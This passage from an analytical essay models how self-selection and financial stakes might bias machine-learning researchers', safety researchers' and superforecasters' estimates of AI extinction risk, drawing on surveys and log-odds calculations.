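Weak selection in both fields can therefore produce as large a gap as strong selection in one. This applies only to safety researchers who came from outside machine learning, such as a student who becomes worried at 19 and goes straight into safety. Researchers who move from machine learning to safety have already been through the selection into machine learning, so selection into safety has to explain the whole difference between 5% and this group's estimates.

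Avoidance also changes how much to correct the safety researchers' estimates. With a noise share of 0.5 and no avoidance, their corrected median is 12%. With the −0.3 correlation, safety researchers are only 1.06 log-odds above the wider pool, and removing half of that gap gives a corrected median of 16%. Machine-learning researchers' estimates need correcting too, because people whose errors made their estimates too low were more likely to join the field. This correction raises their median from 5% to about 7%.

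### Is there any sign of avoidance?

A correlation of −0.3 would require strong selection. It implies that a person who puts the risk at 25% is half as likely to enter machine learning as a person who puts it at 5%. If concern had no effect on entry, about 24% of machine-learning researchers would give estimates of 25% or more, compared with 10% in the model. For a field of 21,800, the number of authors at the six venues, this means about 3,000 fewer people with estimates that high, which is twice the size of the whole safety field. A correlation of −0.1 implies about 800 fewer.

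There does not seem to be a survey that asks students or engineers whether they turned down AI work because of catastrophic risk. The closest evidence is about job worries. Poets&Quants for Undergrads' *AI Pushing Students to Consider Changing Majors* reports that nearly half of college students have considered changing their major because of what AI might do to the job market. These worries could still make people with high catastrophe estimates less likely to enter machine learning, if the students who expect the fastest progress give up on computing and also tend to think AI is more dangerous.

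Temperament could also select machine-learning researchers for low estimates. People who like building things and measuring the results may be drawn to the field, and they may also have little patience for abstract arguments about machines that do not exist yet. This would lower the field's estimates even if nobody stayed away out of conscience.

Selection may also raise machine-learning researchers' estimates. AI Impacts argued that people who expect fast progress are more likely to go into AI. If so, the field attracts people who think the technology will be powerful, and some of them will think it dangerous for the same reason. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers at leading AI companies, universities and elsewhere. Participants at the companies described "deep believers" moving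 there from academia.

Worry can also be a reason to build AI. Coxon wrote that people at Anthropic understand the stakes but think nobody else will act responsibly, so they feel they must get there first. Someone who reasons this way enters machine learning because their estimate is high. If the correlation between people's estimates and their entering the field were +0.1, the wider pool's median would be 3.9%, and the 5% baseline would be too high.

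Estimates from technically able outsiders should help to show whether selection raises or lowers machine-learning researchers' estimates. If worried people avoid AI, outsiders should be more worried than insiders. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, specialists in nuclear and biological risks gave a median estimate of 2% for extinction caused by AI, and AI experts gave 3%. This is the opposite of what avoidance would produce, but the AI experts' 95% confidence interval runs from 0.5% to 10%, so the difference is weak evidence. People who specialise in pandemics may also have chosen their subject partly because they think AI is the smaller danger.

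Computer science professors are a closer match for the wider pool, though some of them work on AI. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 Generation Lab poll of 216 of these professors. In it, 72% were optimistic about where "we will land with AI in the end" and 17% were pessimistic. Among the machine-learning authors surveyed that year, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. The questions differ too much for a precise comparison, but the professors do not seem to include a large group of worried people who stayed out of AI.

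Before the talk, the people whom Kestin and Soares surveyed at Harvard gave a typical estimate of about 50%, so they do look like a wider pool with higher estimates. But they chose to attend, and the formula rules them out as a fair sample of the wider pool. Selection would have to lower the typical estimate from 50% to 5%, a drop of 2.94 in log-odds. With a spread of 1.5 and an entry rate of 10%, the largest drop it could produce, at a correlation of −1, is 2.63.

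The evidence is thin, but most of it suggests a correlation close to zero. A correlation of −0.1 is plausible and would be hard to detect, but nothing found so far supports one of −0.3.

### Does a stake in AI lower people's estimates?

People rarely want to believe that their work could end in disaster, and the high pay of some AI jobs may add to that reluctance. If working in machine learning lowered every researcher's estimate by 0.5 in log-odds, the profession's median without that effect would be 8%, and the gap with safety researchers would shrink from 1.85 to 1.35.

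The most direct test is to compare researchers with different financial stakes in AI. Company researchers generally have more money at stake than academics, yet in 2023 both groups gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions and 5% for an extremely bad outcome on the overall-impact question. The only slight sign of greater optimism in industry was that company researchers gave a median of 12.75% to an extremely good outcome, compared with 10% among academics.

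This counts against the theory that the more money people make from AI, the less danger they see in it. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, partly because rounding can hide a real difference. If 62% of academics and 51% of industry researchers gave estimates of at least 5%, and fewer than half of each group gave 10% or more, both medians would be 5%. If each group's views followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, those shares would put the group means 0.56 apart.

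Opposite effects could also cancel out. If believers in powerful AI move from universities to companies, industry estimates should start out higher, but financial interests could bring them back down to 5%. Academics also have stakes in grants, consulting work and the standing of their subject. A comparison within the profession would not reveal a bias that lowered everyone's estimates equally. It would also miss the effect of unfamiliarity with safety ideas, which *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* linked to low concern, if that unfamiliarity kept estimates low in both companies and universities.

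The interviews suggest that the social pressure to give a low estimate is stronger in universities than in companies. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that their leaders encouraged talk about AI improving itself. One participant said that academics who raised such ideas risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. Sceptics in the study pointed out that companies have an incentive to exaggerate what their systems will be able to do, to impress investors. That incentive could raise estimates of danger. The 25 participants were not a random sample, and ten of them were recruited through personal networks, so the study is better at identifying pressures than at measuring them.

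Some people with very large stakes in AI say openly that the danger is serious. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which describes "a real risk" of AI development outrunning people's ability to control it. In September 2026 a top Anthropic researcher put the chance that AI "could kill all humans" above 10%, according to CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026).

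These examples show that a financial interest does not prevent a high estimate, but the same people might give even higher ones without it. Signing the statement also didn't mean asking their own employer to fall behind, because it calls for tools to slow the whole industry together.

According to Coxon, executives and senior researchers choose moderate words for the press and express more fear in private. If so, public statements understate what insiders believe, and anonymous surveys should understate it less. He also wrote that many people at OpenAI have not "deeply internalized" the stakes, which is closer to discounting, though this is one former employee's impression.

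Researchers in general do not seem keen to play down AI's harms. In 2023 they were about as worried by false information as the Americans in a YouGov poll, 85% of whom were concerned about misleading deepfakes. But the risk of extinction might be a reason to stop doing AI research, while misinformation is not, so researchers have a stronger temptation to ignore the risk of extinction. In the 2023 survey, 55% of researchers said that people's worries about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding AI research. Researchers would give this answer if they really did know better, but also if they were being defensive.

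Machine-learning researchers seem to have become more willing to slow AI down, even though they had more money at stake in 2026 than in 2023. When researchers were asked in 2023 what rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower rate and 39% a faster one. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half favoured slowing or stopping the most advanced work. The two questions differ, but a strong financial bias toward low risk estimates would have pushed the answers toward faster progress.

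A better test would be to ask respondents how much of their wealth and income depends on AI companies, then compare estimates among people with the same employer and type of job. On present evidence, a reduction of a few tenths in log-odds is plausible. To explain the whole gap, the reduction would have to divide the odds given by both academics and company staff by about 6.3, and nothing in the surveys points to that.

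### Selection among forecasters

Critics of the safety researchers often prefer the estimates of the superforecasters, whose median for extinction caused by AI was 0.38%. Defenders reply that selection affects forecasters too, because those who came to think the risk was high might have left to work on safety, so that only the unworried remained.

The reply is right that this kind of selection lowers estimates, but it overstates the effect. If the most worried 10% of superforecasters had all left, the median of those remaining would be at the original group's 45th percentile, only 0.13 standard deviations below the original median. With a spread of 2, bringing the leavers back would raise the median from 0.38% to 0.49%.

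Superforecasters may disagree more than that. The confidence interval for their median, 0.10% to 0.75% with 88 people, suggests a spread of nearly 4. Adding back those who left would then give a median of about 0.63%, still far below the AI experts' 3%. Departures could explain the whole difference between 3% and 0.38% only if everyone who left was more worried than everyone who stayed, and if 70% of superforecasters had left (for a spread of 2) or 40% (for a spread of 4).

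Selection into the superforecaster group is a more promising explanation, because the group is a small elite. Suppose superforecasters are the most accurate 2% of forecasters, estimates have a spread of 2, and accuracy has a correlation of −0.2 with catastrophe estimates. Their average estimate would then be 0.97 below that of other forecasters, which is almost half of the 2.09 gap between them and the AI experts. But this would hardly help the safety researchers' case, because if more accurate people tend to give lower estimates, that is a reason to lower one's own. Someone defending the safety researchers' higher estimates would have to argue that skill at forecasting questions that resolve within a year or two, such as elections and wars, does not carry over to an unprecedented danger.
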